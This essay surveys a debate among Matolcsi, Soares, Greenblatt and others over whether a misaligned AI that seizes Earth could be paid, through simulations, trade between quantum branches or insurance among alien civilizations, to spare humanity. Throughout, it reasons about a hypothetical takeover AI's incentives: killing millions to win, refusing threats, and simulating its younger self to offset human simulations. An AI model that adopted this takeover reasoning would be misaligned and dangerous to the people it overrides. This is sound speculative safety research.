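Parties who reason very differently can still predict each other. Game theorists study an idealized version of this in which each player submits a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too.

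This program is fragile, since a single added space in the code ends the cooperation. A more flexible program could run the other one and copy its move, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. They can avoid this if each cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 percent, and simulates the other the rest of the time. The chain then ends after about a hundred steps on average. The last program cooperates, so the one that copied it cooperates, and so on back to the start. This program also cooperates with Soares's rock, so a greedy player would want one that first checks whether its opponent is a rock.

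An AI and a civilization in another branch can't exchange code, so the civilization would have to work out which AIs could have arisen on other versions of Earth and how they would decide. The AI would have to do the same for a civilization that doesn't exist in its own branch. People today can't do either of these things.

### Matolcsi's simulations

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the party that rewards the AI is therefore a mature civilization, the descendants of humans who built an aligned superintelligence and then settled a large part of the universe. Matolcsi agrees with Soares that people with today's technology couldn't fool a powerful AI with simulations. Soares points out that the AI could, for example, set itself a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, and see whether its world had enough computing power to solve it.

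Humans also cannot compensate the AI with resources it gave them. If they ask for half the universe and promise copies of the AI 1 percent of the universe in return, the AI ends up with 51 percent if it cooperates and everything if it refuses. In Matolcsi's proposal, the parties compensating the AI control resources that this AI never had.

They use some of these to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, they can let life evolve on real planets under a false sky. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, they watch what it does. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave humans unharmed, and bind itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does, the successors reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, on condition that it tortures no sentient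 beings there. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a server to run on.

Nobody alive today can force these successors to carry out the plan. One commenter compared a promise made now to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a child who had solemnly promised a hundred-millionth of it would probably pay. Another commenter observed that the AI doesn't need to be sure the successors will keep the promise. If it thinks there is an even chance they will, and the branches have equal measure, it can expect five planets in return for one.

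### Counting copies

If an AI wants paperclips anywhere in reality, the number of simulations does not by itself affect its decision. In the earlier case, the AI refuses an offer of ten planets because human success has a measure of only 0.05. It also refuses if the successors simulate one AI and pay the ten planets to that copy.

Now suppose they run a hundred simulations and divide the same ten planets among them. If each copy counts as much as a real AI in the same branch, the AI has about an 84 percent chance of being a copy. But cooperating still produces only ten planets at a measure of 0.05, so the AI refuses. If they give each copy ten planets, the total is a thousand planets, worth 50 at that measure, and the AI accepts. It would accept just as readily if they simulated one AI and gave it a thousand planets.

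Soares made the same point in the comments, using an example in which humans survive in one branch in a billion and run a trillion copies of the AI. The AI is then a thousand times as likely to be a copy as an original, yet it can still work out that taking the universe in front of it produces more paperclips. In his example, the AI would have to give up the whole universe to spare humanity, far more than Matolcsi asks for, but the point about copies holds however much it must give up.

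Matolcsi accepts this for an ideal maximizer, but he doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival may be moved by an 84 percent chance that someone else controls its off switch. One that follows CDT responds only to the chance that it is a copy. The successors give up little by splitting a reward among many copies, and they may have to run the AI anyway to predict it reliably.

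Relying on the number of copies also has a weakness, because the misaligned AI can run simulations too. A commenter pointed out that, after winning, the AI could simulate its younger self in far greater numbers, so the young AI would expect to be in a world where taking Earth goes unpunished. Matolcsi answered that most of the resources would go to rewarding the copies, and that an AI with linear returns would not be willing to give as much as some humans would for Earth.

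### Offers and threats

Soares calls it a threat when someone tries to change another agent's behaviour by committing to make that agent worse off, even though doing so would leave him worse off too. In his example, surviving humans run huge numbers of copies of an AI that cares only about its reward signal, and set the signal to zero for every copy that betrays them.

An agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to threaten it. If it never gives in, anyone who carries out a threat uses up resources and gains nothing. The humans might be stubborn enough to punish the copies anyway, but Soares strongly suspects that the AI would still refuse. If it yielded to people who ignore incentives, others would have a reason to make themselves equally stubborn. A reputation for accepting good offers, by contrast, attracts more of them, and an agent that turns down an offer is no worse off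 than if nobody had made it.

Matolcsi therefore tries to rely on rewards alone. A paperclip maximizer that fails the test loses no planets it would otherwise have had. For an AI that cares only about surviving, he proposes certain survival if it hands power to an aligned successor, a 50 percent chance if it only spares Earth, and at most 25 percent if it does neither. He offers some chance even in the last case so that every simulated AI gains from having been created.

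A survival-seeking AI might still see a threat here. If nobody ran simulations, it would be sure to survive once it had won. With the hundred copies described above, it has a 16 percent chance of being the original, which survives whatever it does. Its overall chance of survival is 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 58 percent if it spares Earth, and 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.25 = 37 percent if it doesn't, so the simulations have made it worse off either way. An AI that wants as many surviving copies of itself as possible gains from the plan, but one that cares only about its own chances has some reason to ignore it, as Soares predicts.

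### Mercy during the takeover

An AI gives up the most by sparing humans during its takeover and just after it. The fastest route to power may involve weapons that kill millions, and an AI racing against rivals could lose to them if it chose a slower one. At that stage it may also be bad at predicting what a distant civilization will do. A commenter who agreed with most of Matolcsi's post argued that the trade could fail for this reason. If the AI would act the same way early on whether or not the distant civilization intended to reward it, and the civilization knows this, then the civilization has no reason to reward it for those early acts.

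An AI can postpone part of the decision. Another commenter suggested that it could keep humans alive until it was able to predict its potential trading partners well, and kill them then if no trade was available. It would give up little sunlight by waiting, since it has no use for Earth's small share until late. But it would still have to work around humans while it seized power and built its first industry.

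A clear public promise could partly replace prediction, because even a young AI can read one. The commenter who raised the timing problem thought that at least a binding, well-specified commitment from humanity would be needed. Other branches or aliens would have to make similar commitments, since humans who have lost their planet have nothing left to trade.

Matolcsi would reduce the number of planets the AI receives in proportion to the number of people it kills, but he concedes that this loss is negligible compared with a better chance of winning the universe. The prospect of losing planets wouldn't stop the AI from destroying the United States if that helped it win, but it would give the AI a reason to leave Papua New Guinea alone.

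## Whether branches exist in which the same humans succeeded

The people most likely to offer an AI something in exchange for sparing the humans on a conquered Earth are those same humans in a branch where they succeeded. Soares warns, in a comment quoted in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean they succeed in 20 percent of future branches.

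### Credence and measure

Nobody can count branches. An experiment with three possible outcomes produces an enormous number of branches for each outcome before it is over, because quantum interactions happen constantly and everywhere. The philosopher David Wallace stresses that no natural definition of a branch fixes the number, and *One world versus many* (2009), a paper critical of the many-worlds reading, agrees. "A fifth of branches" must therefore mean branches that carry a fifth of the measure, which in quantum mechanics is the square of a quantity called amplitude. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* argues that a believer in many worlds should care about her future branches in proportion to this measure. The trade requires an AI that likewise values paperclips in each branch in proportion to the branch's measure.

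Suppose well-informed people on two different Earths give alignment a 20 percent chance. On the first, success depends on chance events, such as whether a researcher has an idea in time or an accident alarms a government early enough. If these events trace back to quantum randomness, the branches where alignment succeeds could have a measure of 0.2, and the paperclip AI would accept ten planets in exchange for sparing Earth, as before.

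On the second Earth, success depends on whether the facts of computer science allow a civilization to reach an aligned AI by bumbling. Those facts are the same in every branch, so either nearly every branch succeeds and hardly any humans need saving, or nearly every branch fails and hardly any humans can offer the AI anything in return for sparing the others. An AI that has won on the second Earth has good evidence that nearly every branch fails, so it is like someone who has already calculated the digit of pi.

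Our own chance of survival probably depends both on facts that are the same in every branch and on luck that differs between branches. *Quantum Immortality* describes someone who expects AI to kill everyone. She gives a 10 percent chance to being wrong about the danger, which would be true in every branch, and 1 in 128 to humanity getting extremely lucky, which would happen only in some. The essay uses these figures to ask what a survivor should conclude about why she survived, but they also apply to the trade. Her overall chance of survival is about 11 percent. If an AI does take over, though, she was right about the danger, so humans succeeded only in the lucky branches. Those branches have a measure of 1/128, so the humans in them would have to offer more than 127 planets for Earth.

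*Even if we lose, we win* reaches a similar result for an AI with diminishing returns. If aligned AIs have 10 percent of the measure and paperclip AIs have the rest, and both kinds value resources logarithmically, they can agree that every universe becomes 10 percent utopia and 90 percent paperclips. According to the post, this works only if the uncertainty about alignment comes from chance events. If the paperclip AI looks back and finds that humans chose the same bad plans in almost every branch, the humans' fair share could be too small for the AI to give them even a solar system.

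### Seventy-five coin flips

Soares suspects that the outcome on Earth is grossly overdetermined: so many causes push the same way that few chance events could reverse it. He doesn't claim to know which way they push. In his example, humans would have survived only if 75 separate quantum events, each with even odds, had all gone differently. Each event halves the survivors' measure, leaving them with 1/2^75. An AI with linear returns would value a star in the survivors' branch at that fraction of a star in its own.

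| Even-odds events that must all go right | Measure of the survivors | Stars they must offer for each star spared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | more than 1 |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | more than 127 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about a million |
| 33 | about 1 in 9 billion | about 9 billion |
| 75 | about 1 in 3.8 × 10^22 | about 3.8 × 10^22 |

At 75 events, the survivors couldn't buy a single star for the losers with all the matter they own.

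In the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares explained that he chose seventy-five because it is the threshold at which a whole universe no longer buys one star, and that he hadn't tried to estimate humanity's actual odds. He also guessed that, if people are going to die, the branches in which those same people survive are even thinner.

The threshold depends on how much the AI gives up by sparing humans. If it gives up only Earth's matter, about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass, the survivors could compensate it through about 18 more halvings, up to roughly 93. Sparing humans might instead delay the AI's expansion into space by a year, which Matolcsi estimates would lose it no more than a hundred-millionth of everything it can reach. If the loss were that large, the survivors would run out of resources at 27 events.

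Soares's rough rule is that the number of events needed is about the number of bits it would take to specify an aligned AI to the people trying to build one. A bit is the information in one coin flip, and nine characters of plain text take 72 bits. If humans could survive only if they happened to find a missing design, the number of events needed would quickly pass 75.

Humans may have other ways to survive, however. Matolcsi imagined a war over Taiwan that halts chip production while the president of El Salvador is persuaded to legalize experiments on designer babies, and the experiments work. He argued that many ways to succeed don't depend on computer science at all. One chance in a quadrillion is about 2^-50, so the total probability of success can be as low as 2^-75 only if every such path is far less likely than one in a quadrillion. Soares replied that he wouldn't be shocked if the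 total were that low, since chance events such as a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm might not be enough to change the outcome.

### How far back the branches split

Soares described a trade-off that depends on when the survivors' branch split from ours. If it split later, its people are more nearly the same people as us and care more about what happens to us, but humanity survives in fewer such branches. If it split earlier, humanity survives in more branches, but the survivors have a larger variety of lost populations to care about and less reason to single out ours.

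On the narrowest definition, "the same humans" are the people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming. Only branches that split after that moment contain those exact people, and by then almost nothing would save them. The broadest definition includes all evolved life, some of which might give up resources to rescue any other species. This leads to the idea of insurance among alien civilizations.

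Much depends on whom people count as themselves. A friend of Soares once tossed a quantum coin to decide who got a treat, lost, and mourned that a different person would eat it. Matolcsi is much less strict. He observed that two years from now, most branches will contain someone with his memories and his ID card, and that person will want to save the others. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt would include branches that split 35 years ago. Many people now over 50 exist in those branches, and he thinks they would care about the other versions of themselves and their children, probably discounting them by less than a factor of ten.

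Matolcsi also argued that the ratio of saved to lost branches matters, not the number lost. Suppose that one in a thousand of the branches that split from ours 35 years ago survives, measured by weight, and that each surviving branch sets aside 10,000 planets. The AIs would then get about ten planets for every planet they give up. If the branches split only two years ago and one in a million survives, the AIs would get only a hundredth of a planet for each one. People may care less about branches that split off earlier, but under Greenblatt's discount, survivors who would give 10,000 planets for a near-copy of their world would still give at least 1,000 for a more distant relative. With one in a thousand surviving, that is just enough to match what the AIs give up. An earlier split therefore helps if it raises the survival rate by more than it lowers people's concern. The survivors would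 also need to know which lost worlds to give planets for.

In his post, Matolcsi asked why the starting point shouldn't be even earlier, 200 years ago. He thinks a civilization only has to be similar enough to ours that his making the proposal is evidence that somebody there would make it too. He then suggested that our decision is partly responsible for saving us, because our willingness to pay is evidence about theirs. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman pull a woman from a burning building and says he would do the same if he were that big and strong. Matolcsi accepted the comparison for rescuers who branched off long ago, but rejected it for genetic copies of people alive today, whose decisions he thinks are fairly strongly correlated with ours.

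Matolcsi also suggested ways to influence an AI that concludes its own humans never had a chance. The successful civilization could simulate worlds that are worse coordinated than its own was, so that a hopeless-looking humanity would no longer be evidence that nobody succeeded. It could give the simulated worlds a small reachable universe, so that the AI would suspect the people outside the simulation were much richer. It could also tamper with the AI's reasoning to make human success look less likely than it was, though he wasn't sure this would be ethical. Greenblatt objected that simulating less competent civilizations would only influence an AI that follows causal decision theory or reasons badly about decisions. A commenter added that an AI can't know how capable humans are until it gathers evidence, and that under Matolcsi's rules it may have to commit to sparing them before it does.

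### What one career implies

Soares has spent years trying to prevent an AI takeover. Matolcsi asked why he didn't earn money to buy malaria bednets instead, if he thought the outcome was so firmly fixed. Soares answered that even in a fully deterministic universe, someone who doesn't know whether it will survive has no reason to give up on it. Matolcsi accepted this but thought it missed his point, which was about how much quantum events could change.

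He argues that quantum fluctuations helped determine that Soares was conceived rather than a less gifted sibling. If all the quantum fluctuations of the last 50 years change the probability of success by at most 2^-75, then neither Soares's existence nor anything he achieves can change it by more than that. Someone with so little influence would do more good by providing bednets. Since Soares evidently believes his work is worthwhile, he can't also believe that the share of branches from 50 years ago in which humanity succeeds is that small.

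Greenblatt assumed that Soares was 35 and that, if Soares had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by one in ten billion. A much smaller effect would make his choice of career surprising. A little quantum randomness 35 years ago, perhaps one event with even odds, decided whether someone like him was born, so one such coin flip can change the risk by one in ten billion. Seventy-five coin flips should be able to change it by more, and one in ten billion is already about four trillion times as large as 2^-75.

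The argument also works over a shorter period. Greenblatt supposed that about ten quantum events, starting ten years ago, could spare Soares an illness and give him an extra week of work by changing the weather or which children were born. That week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career and lowers the risk by about one in ten trillion. This reduction is still billions of times as large as 2^-75.

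Greenblatt called his argument messy, and its weakest part is the figure of one in ten billion. That figure is an average over things Soares doesn't know, including how hard alignment is. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the outcome is still sensitive to what people do, in which case Soares's career lowers the risk by one in a hundred million, and a 99 percent chance that nothing he does matters. The average is then one in ten billion, and his career makes sense. But an AI that has taken over is most likely in a world where nothing he did mattered, and there the branches in which humans survive could be as rare as Soares says. The argument refutes someone who is confident that the odds are 2^-75 whatever the facts about alignment, but not someone who thinks they are that low in most of the worlds we lose.

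Its assumption about careers is also open to question. A commenter noted that people vote even when one vote won't change the result, and that someone who doesn't follow CDT could work on alignment for similar reasons. At very long odds, bednets are the better choice only for someone who counts mostly people alive now. Anyone who also counts the people a settled universe could hold might accept far worse odds.

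Soares answered that it depends on how far back one starts. He thought it very likely that 75 events starting 50 years ago would be enough to save humanity, because that many events can replace a large part of the population with different people. He guessed that saving a doomed Earth starting now would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that arguments could change his mind. He thought the points of no return might be weeks, months or years back, but probably not decades. He agreed that his choices matter only in worlds whose survival depends on them.

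This puts the two sides closer together than they sound. If one branch in ten billion survives, its people must offer ten billion stars for each star they want spared. Soares's threshold implies a universe of about 4 × 10^22 stars, so ten billion stars would be about one part in four trillion of what they own. They could easily offer enough if the AI had to give up no more than one star to spare humans. If it had to give up a hundred-millionth of its universe, they would need a hundred universes. Greenblatt himself said that one in ten billion would be rough for the trade.

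### Choosing a plan by lot

If success depends on a fixed fact about alignment, humans could still make sure that their branches differ by choosing what to try at random. A LessWrong post from May 2025 had this question as its title: *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*

Suppose there are ten plans for aligning an AI, only one works, and nobody can tell which. If people adopt the same plan in every branch, there is a 10 percent chance that all the branches succeed and a 90 percent chance that none do. If a quantum device picks the plan, a tenth of the branches are certain to succeed, and people there can save the rest by offering the misaligned AIs more than nine planets for each Earth they spare. The expected share of branches that succeed is 10 percent either way. Someone who mainly wants the people she knows to live will prefer the quantum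 device, while a total utilitarian gains nothing from it.

Randomizing lowers the average chance of success when one plan looks better than the others. Suppose the favourite has a 30 percent chance of being the one that works and the other nine plans share the remaining 70 percent. Drawing evenly among the ten cuts the average rate of success from 30 percent to 10. If the device instead picks the favourite 90 percent of the time and otherwise draws evenly from the other nine, the average falls only to about 28 percent. When the favourite turns out to be wrong, one branch in 90 still succeeds, and the people in that branch have to offer more than 89 planets for each Earth.

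*Even if we lose, we win* suggests something like this, in which a large group of alignment researchers agree to pursue whichever plan a quantum random number selects. One commenter doubted that it would help much. If the paperclip AI puts humanity's chance at 10^-25, the other plans would have to cover far more possibilities than the favourite does, and they probably don't. In the example above, one of the ten plans was sure to work, but if none of them works, choosing among them at random saves nobody.

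The randomness has to come from a quantum source and affect whether humans succeed. Painting houses in quantum-random colours would create many branches, but nearly all of them would have the same outcome for humanity.

*Measure is unceasing*, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (2022), proposed deliberately splitting the timeline as a defence against extinction in general. It acknowledged that this would be useless if many-worlds is wrong, but considered it worth the money because the downside seemed bounded. In the discussion of *splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, a commenter thought it astronomically unlikely that splitting would determine whether any branches survive, because there are so many that some probably survive anyway. That is a strong objection if the goal is for humanity to survive somewhere. A trade with a misaligned AI requires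 much more than survival somewhere, because a branch with a measure of 10^-25 may well exist and still be too small to give the AI a reason to spare anyone.

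## Insurance among civilizations that do not know their fate

If the branches in which humans succeed are too small a share of the total to compensate misaligned AIs for sparing humanity in the others, other species might compensate them instead. Somewhere a species may have evolved, built powerful AI and kept control of it. It would have no relatives on Earth, but it once faced the same danger and would have wanted someone to rescue it if things had gone badly.

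Greenblatt developed this argument in an exchange with Soares in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He began by assuming that evolved species would spend about a millionth of their resources on saving aliens. Soares doubted this, because he expected a species to concentrate on creatures more like itself and saw nothing in UDT or FDT that would make it spend resources on "particularly foolish and doomed aliens". Greenblatt admitted that he had taken an argument for saving your own kind and applied it to everyone. He then offered a model in which strangers have a selfish reason to save each other.

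### Three planets

In Greenblatt's model, life has evolved on three planets of equal measure in the same universe. The inhabitants of each planet put the chance of an AI takeover there at 50 percent, and the outcomes are independent. Everyone knows all of this. The inhabitants badly want to live, and those on each planet would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources if they win, in exchange for surviving if they lose. Since the planets share a universe, the winners can eventually trade with the AIs on the losing planets by ordinary means.

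Under the deal, civilizations that keep control of their AIs give resources to misaligned AIs that have taken over other planets, in exchange for leaving the inhabitants alive. A civilization that would have given nothing if it had kept control gets no help if it loses control.

Without the deal, each planet's people have a 50 percent chance of survival. With it, they die only if all three planets lose (a probability of 0.5³ = 12.5 percent), so their chance of survival rises to 87.5 percent. This assumes that every winner honors the deal and every AI accepts it.

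Each planet also gives up little under the deal. There is a 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent chance that a planet loses and at least one of the others wins, in which case its people live when they would otherwise have died. It is equally likely that the planet wins and at least one of the others loses, in which case it gives up at most a thousandth of its resources. A planet that wins alone has to divide its thousandth between two AIs.

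Without signing an agreement, each of the three planets works out what they would all have agreed to, and the winners act on it. A winner therefore gives up resources for insurance it turned out not to need, as a UDT agent hands over money in counterfactual mugging. Matolcsi worried that he might not follow through himself, because a million years after surviving, with his friends safe, he might reconsider and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all.

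Soares agreed that the three planets would make the deal if they had no other options. His objections concern civilizations that have other options and whose failures may not be independent.

### When everyone fails together

A fire insurer can pay for one burned house because most of the other houses are still standing. If the whole town burns, the policies are worthless. The three planets have the same problem if a single fact about computer science determines the outcome on all of them. They then all win or all lose, so each planet's chance of survival stays at 50 percent however many join.

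The truth could also lie in between. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, giving each planet a 90 percent chance of success, or hard, giving each a 10 percent chance. A planet that doesn't know which is true still puts its own chance at 50 percent. At least one of the three planets almost certainly succeeds if alignment is easy, but the chance is only 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, if it is hard. Averaging the two gives each planet a 63.5 percent chance of survival, so the pool adds 13.5 percentage points, compared with 37.5 before.

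| How the planets' fates are linked | 3 planets | 10 planets | 100 planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 87.5% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Alignment easy or hard for all, with some luck | 63.5% | 82.6% | nearly 100% |
| One fact decides every outcome | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A larger pool can therefore make up for partly shared risk, though the winners have to give up more to save the losers. If alignment is hard and 100 planets have joined, about ten of them win, and each has to save nine others. A winner that gives up a thousandth of its resources can offer each AI only a nine-thousandth. If each planet instead had independent even odds, there would be about one loser for each winner, and each AI could receive the full thousandth.

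One possible explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, is that every civilization eventually runs into the same unforeseen catastrophe, even when it tries to avoid extinction. This would be the worst case for insurance. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, suggest that a civilization could escape by choosing its future path at random. Random choices would also make the pool more useful, because its members would be less likely to fail together. If the same one of ten plans works everywhere, as in the earlier example, and each planet draws a plan at random, the chance that at least one planet draws the right plan is 27 percent with three planets and 99.5 percent with fifty. If all fifty adopt the same plan, it is 10 percent.

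### The smoker who wants cancer insurance

Soares objected that competent civilizations can improve their estimates by thinking a little longer, and that once they know they are likely to win, they have no reason to share risks with those who are likely to lose. He wrote that people don't join a cancer insurance pool with a man who has smoked all his life and has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat. Smoking stands for being "a bunch of incompetent disaster-monkeys" and the tumour for imminent death by AI. Somebody may still donate to the smoker's medical bills, but that would be charity.

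Greenblatt replied that the smoker would have wanted to join at age ten, before he started smoking. He imagined a society of selfish people in which everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old could agree to give up a millionth of that fortune if she gets it, in return for very good health insurance if she doesn't. Many people would take the offer, and the insurers would profit greatly. People already try to buy life insurance early, while they know little about their future health. Greenblatt thought they don't insure their whole future income because people are irrational, there are legal obstacles, and those most likely to claim tend to sign up first.

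He also adapted the argument to the planets. Suppose each planet could find out, by thinking for a while, whether its risk of takeover is 99.99999 percent or 0.0000001 percent. If they all do this before deciding whether to join, the safe planets stay out, because they have about a one in a billion chance of ever needing help. The doomed planets can then insure only each other, and each has a one in ten million chance of being able to help. Before anyone investigates, each planet's chance of survival is then back to 50 percent, compared with 87.5 percent if all three join first. Finding out doesn't change the danger, but everyone does better by agreeing before they find out.

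Soares anticipated something like this. His smoker argues that the others would have wanted to join the insurance pool before they opened their eyes and saw who had tumours, and they answer that they aren't smokers. The ten-year-old once knew nothing about her future health, but a civilization may never have been that ignorant of its own competence. Soares suspects that a civilization able to handle AI can already see better options by the time it first considers the pool.

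### A contract that is void if you think too hard

Members of the pool have to decide without using what they know about their own competence. Soares compares this to being offered money to make a decision without using some fact. You should weigh the money against the value of the information, which is how much better you would expect to do if you could use the fact. You also have to make this comparison without using the fact.

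If the fact is a late digit of pi, knowing it is useful for little except avoiding the payment, so a large prize easily outweighs that knowledge, unless the person making the offer chose the digit to cheat you. Information about its own competence is much more valuable to a civilization, because competence affects how well it reasons about everything, including which insurance to buy. Soares compared the offer to a contract that is void if you read the fine print or think about it too hard, and he thinks competent civilizations would be right to suspect that someone was trying to cheat them.

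Suppose that joining the pool raises a civilization's chance of survival by 37.5 percentage points, as in the model. Thinking carefully might reveal another arrangement that requires the same sacrifice and raises the chance by 45 points, but a civilization that thinks carefully loses its place in the pool. It should therefore think carefully only if its chance of finding the better arrangement is above 37.5/45, or about 83 percent. Three planets with no alternatives should join, while a civilization nearly sure it can find something better should look for it instead.

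Soares thinks a civilization can get better insurance against threats from within. A competent civilization might contain a small group of rogues with a slight chance of staging an uprising and launching an AI before it is ready. Since the civilization knows these people and their project, it can probably work out what their AI would want and offer to pay that AI directly in the branches where the rogues succeed. It would know much less about the AIs that killed some distant species. He expects enough opportunities like this to use up a civilization's insurance budget before it notices strangers asking for help. A competent civilization might also pay for branches of its own history that went wrong.

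Soares said that this argument was not conclusive and that he had no full account of how an agent should set aside logical facts it already knows. Two replies in the same thread weaken the argument.

James Faville, a commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, pointed out that present-day humans can't make their decisions depend on those of aliens, and couldn't rescue anyone if they did. If humans solve alignment, an aligned AI will do the trading for them, and how well it reasons may depend little on how competent its makers were. Such an AI could take into account the whole physical history of a civilization up to roughly our own time. It would have to set aside only the logical facts that determine whether a civilization with that history solves alignment, which Faville thought was quite similar to setting aside a digit of pi.

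If that is right, the pool no longer depends on its members avoiding careful thought, but it still depends on an AI being willing to set aside facts it knows.

Faville also questioned how much it matters that the surviving branches are thin. He granted that an insurer that wants to avoid the worst outcomes may prefer partners that actually exist, since a partner that never came into being can't help anyone. But an agent that wants to maximize its resources has less reason to be selective. It can deal with a partner that might have existed, provided the terms compensate it for the risk, just as Omega's $10,000 compensates for the chance of losing $100.

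On this view, the AI weights humanity's offer by the chance of success humanity seemed to have in advance. If that chance was 15 percent, humans have to offer about seven times the resources the AI gives up by sparing them. The later discovery that the surviving branches have a measure of 2^-75 doesn't change this amount. This view would remove Soares's main objection to trade between branches, but only if the AI keeps bargains with people it has since learned almost certainly don't exist anywhere.

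### Civilizations that look alike today

Greenblatt's own reply was to propose a pool of only those civilizations that look about as competent as ours does today. No member would have to ignore signs that it was more competent than the others, so nobody would need to trick a more competent civilization into joining.

He took Soares to put the risk of takeover at roughly 85 percent. That leaves humanity about a 15 percent chance of being one of the winners that pay, so it wouldn't join the pool only to collect. Someone who thinks the risk is that high should still want insurance if they care a great deal about survival, though the premiums will be higher than a safer civilization's.

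The insurance then depends on how many of these civilizations win. Greenblatt expected their fates to be closely linked but thought it very unlikely that more than 99.9 percent of them would lose. Even in the worst tenth of cases where our own world is taken over and the facts about alignment are bad, he thought Soares should expect more than 0.1 percent to keep control. His own guess for those cases was 30 percent, though he said he hadn't thought about it very carefully.

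If 0.1 percent of civilizations win, each winner has 999 losers to save. A winner that gives up a thousandth of its resources can then offer each AI about a millionth of what the winner owns. Greenblatt thought this should easily be enough, but that depends on how much the AI gives up by sparing humans. If 15 percent win, each winner has fewer than six losers to save, and the same thousandth lets it offer each AI about one part in 5,700. These calculations assume that winning civilizations have, on average, as much measure as losing ones.

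Soares replied that failures across the pool might be "hypercorrelated." In many of the cases where he expects humanity to die, Earth doesn't come close to succeeding, but dath ilan, a fictional civilization far better than ours at solving such problems, would have succeeded. Other civilizations that look as doomed as ours would then fail for the same reason, so pooling with them would be little better than pooling with all the branches of human history from the last 12,000 years.

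An insurance pool that admits only similar civilizations doesn't require any member to overlook an advantage, but its members are likely to fail together. Admitting dath ilan would add a member able to help the others, but dath ilan has a good reason to stay out. Greenblatt's 0.1 percent is a judgment about how much luck and small differences matter among civilizations like ours, and nobody in the exchange derived it from a model of how such civilizations develop. Soares claimed only a decent chance that failures are this closely linked, so the insurance could still work if they are not.

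Greenblatt also thought Soares was looking for flaws in one particular contract, when the important question was whether any arrangement of this kind could work. He argued that people who want very much to live have a lot to gain, that keeping them alive would take few resources, and that a mature civilization could settle the details later. He wasn't urging anyone to adopt the plan and didn't know whether it would be worth the resources.

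After reading the comments on his proposal, Matolcsi wrote that he would now put more emphasis on a kind of insurance contract among young civilizations that do not know their chances of aligning AI or how large their universe is compared with others. Those that align AI and find themselves in a relatively large universe rescue the rest. The plan to simulate civilizations less competent than our own becomes part of this contract. We decide to rescue them before we know how competent we are, and hope that more competent civilizations decided the same about us.

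Greenblatt accepted this for differences in competence but not for differences in size. He thought a civilization would have to contribute more to save people in places with greater measure. Matolcsi also saw a difficulty. If there is a largest universe and its inhabitants learn that they live in it, they know that nobody richer will rescue them, so they lose their selfish reason to contribute, just as a civilization does when it learns that it is safe.

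### Contract or charity

Soares had compared humans who take some credit for their own rescue to a child watching a fireman save a woman. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, asked whether Soares really meant that the child was partly responsible. Porter thought that by common sense the child deserves no credit, because credit for a decision belongs to whoever made it. Soares replied that he had meant the comparison to show how absurd claiming such credit was, and that the analogy would have been closer if the fireman had been saving the child.

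A fireman acts out of charity if he rescues anyone he finds in a burning building, regardless of what they would do in his place. Under an insurance contract, he would save only children who would themselves have become firemen and run into burning buildings. The child's character would then matter a great deal, although the child would still do none of the rescuing.

Soares thinks most rescuers would be acting out of charity. People who imagine humanity reaching the stars often say they would buy back aliens killed by other AIs and give them good lives, usually without adding that they would do it only for aliens who would have done the same for us. He infers that they are motivated by care for strangers rather than by a bargain, and that what the rescued get would depend heavily on the whims of their rescuers. His earlier arguments had implied that the share of aliens acting out of contractual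 obligation is vanishingly small, but after a private discussion with Matolcsi he conceded that it is not.

Charity would help species that never thought of insurance, including ones that would have refused to take part. It wouldn't require humans to adopt any policy in advance, and nobody would have to verify what a dead civilization would have done if it had survived. But a donor owes humans nothing and may prefer another cause.

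Either kind of rescuer might also bypass the AI. Soares suggested that distant members of the pool could recreate the victims in simulations at home, so they wouldn't have to trade with the AI that killed them. He wasn't sure that identifying a dead civilization would be much harder than working out what to offer the AI. The humans on Earth would still die, and only their copies would live on in the simulations.

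Greenblatt ended the exchange by agreeing that kindness is more likely than insurance to save humanity. He still thought insurance was reasonably likely to matter, because those acting out of kindness may not set aside enough resources. Civilizations honoring the insurance contract could then make up the difference. Insurance would add almost nothing if charity alone already offered each AI more than it would lose by sparing its planet.

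## Whether an AI's goals can be met far away, and how a payer would know them

An insurer or a donor in another branch can compensate an AI only with something the AI values having in that branch. The easiest AI to compensate is one that values paperclips wherever they are. Training could produce an AI that wants something else, which a distant payer may be unable to supply or may never learn about.

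### Paperclips here and paperclips anywhere

*Universes can specialize*, an essay on trade between universes, argues that each universe should produce whatever it is best suited to produce, for the benefit of everyone who cooperates in the same way. A reader objected that trade on Earth moves goods to the people who want them, and nobody can ship anything here from another universe. The author agreed that the argument depends on people caring about goods in other universes, but expected that many do.

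A misaligned AI might want paperclips in any branch or only in its own. Training can't determine which, because nothing the AI does in training noticeably changes the number of paperclips in other branches, so both kinds of AI would earn the same scores.

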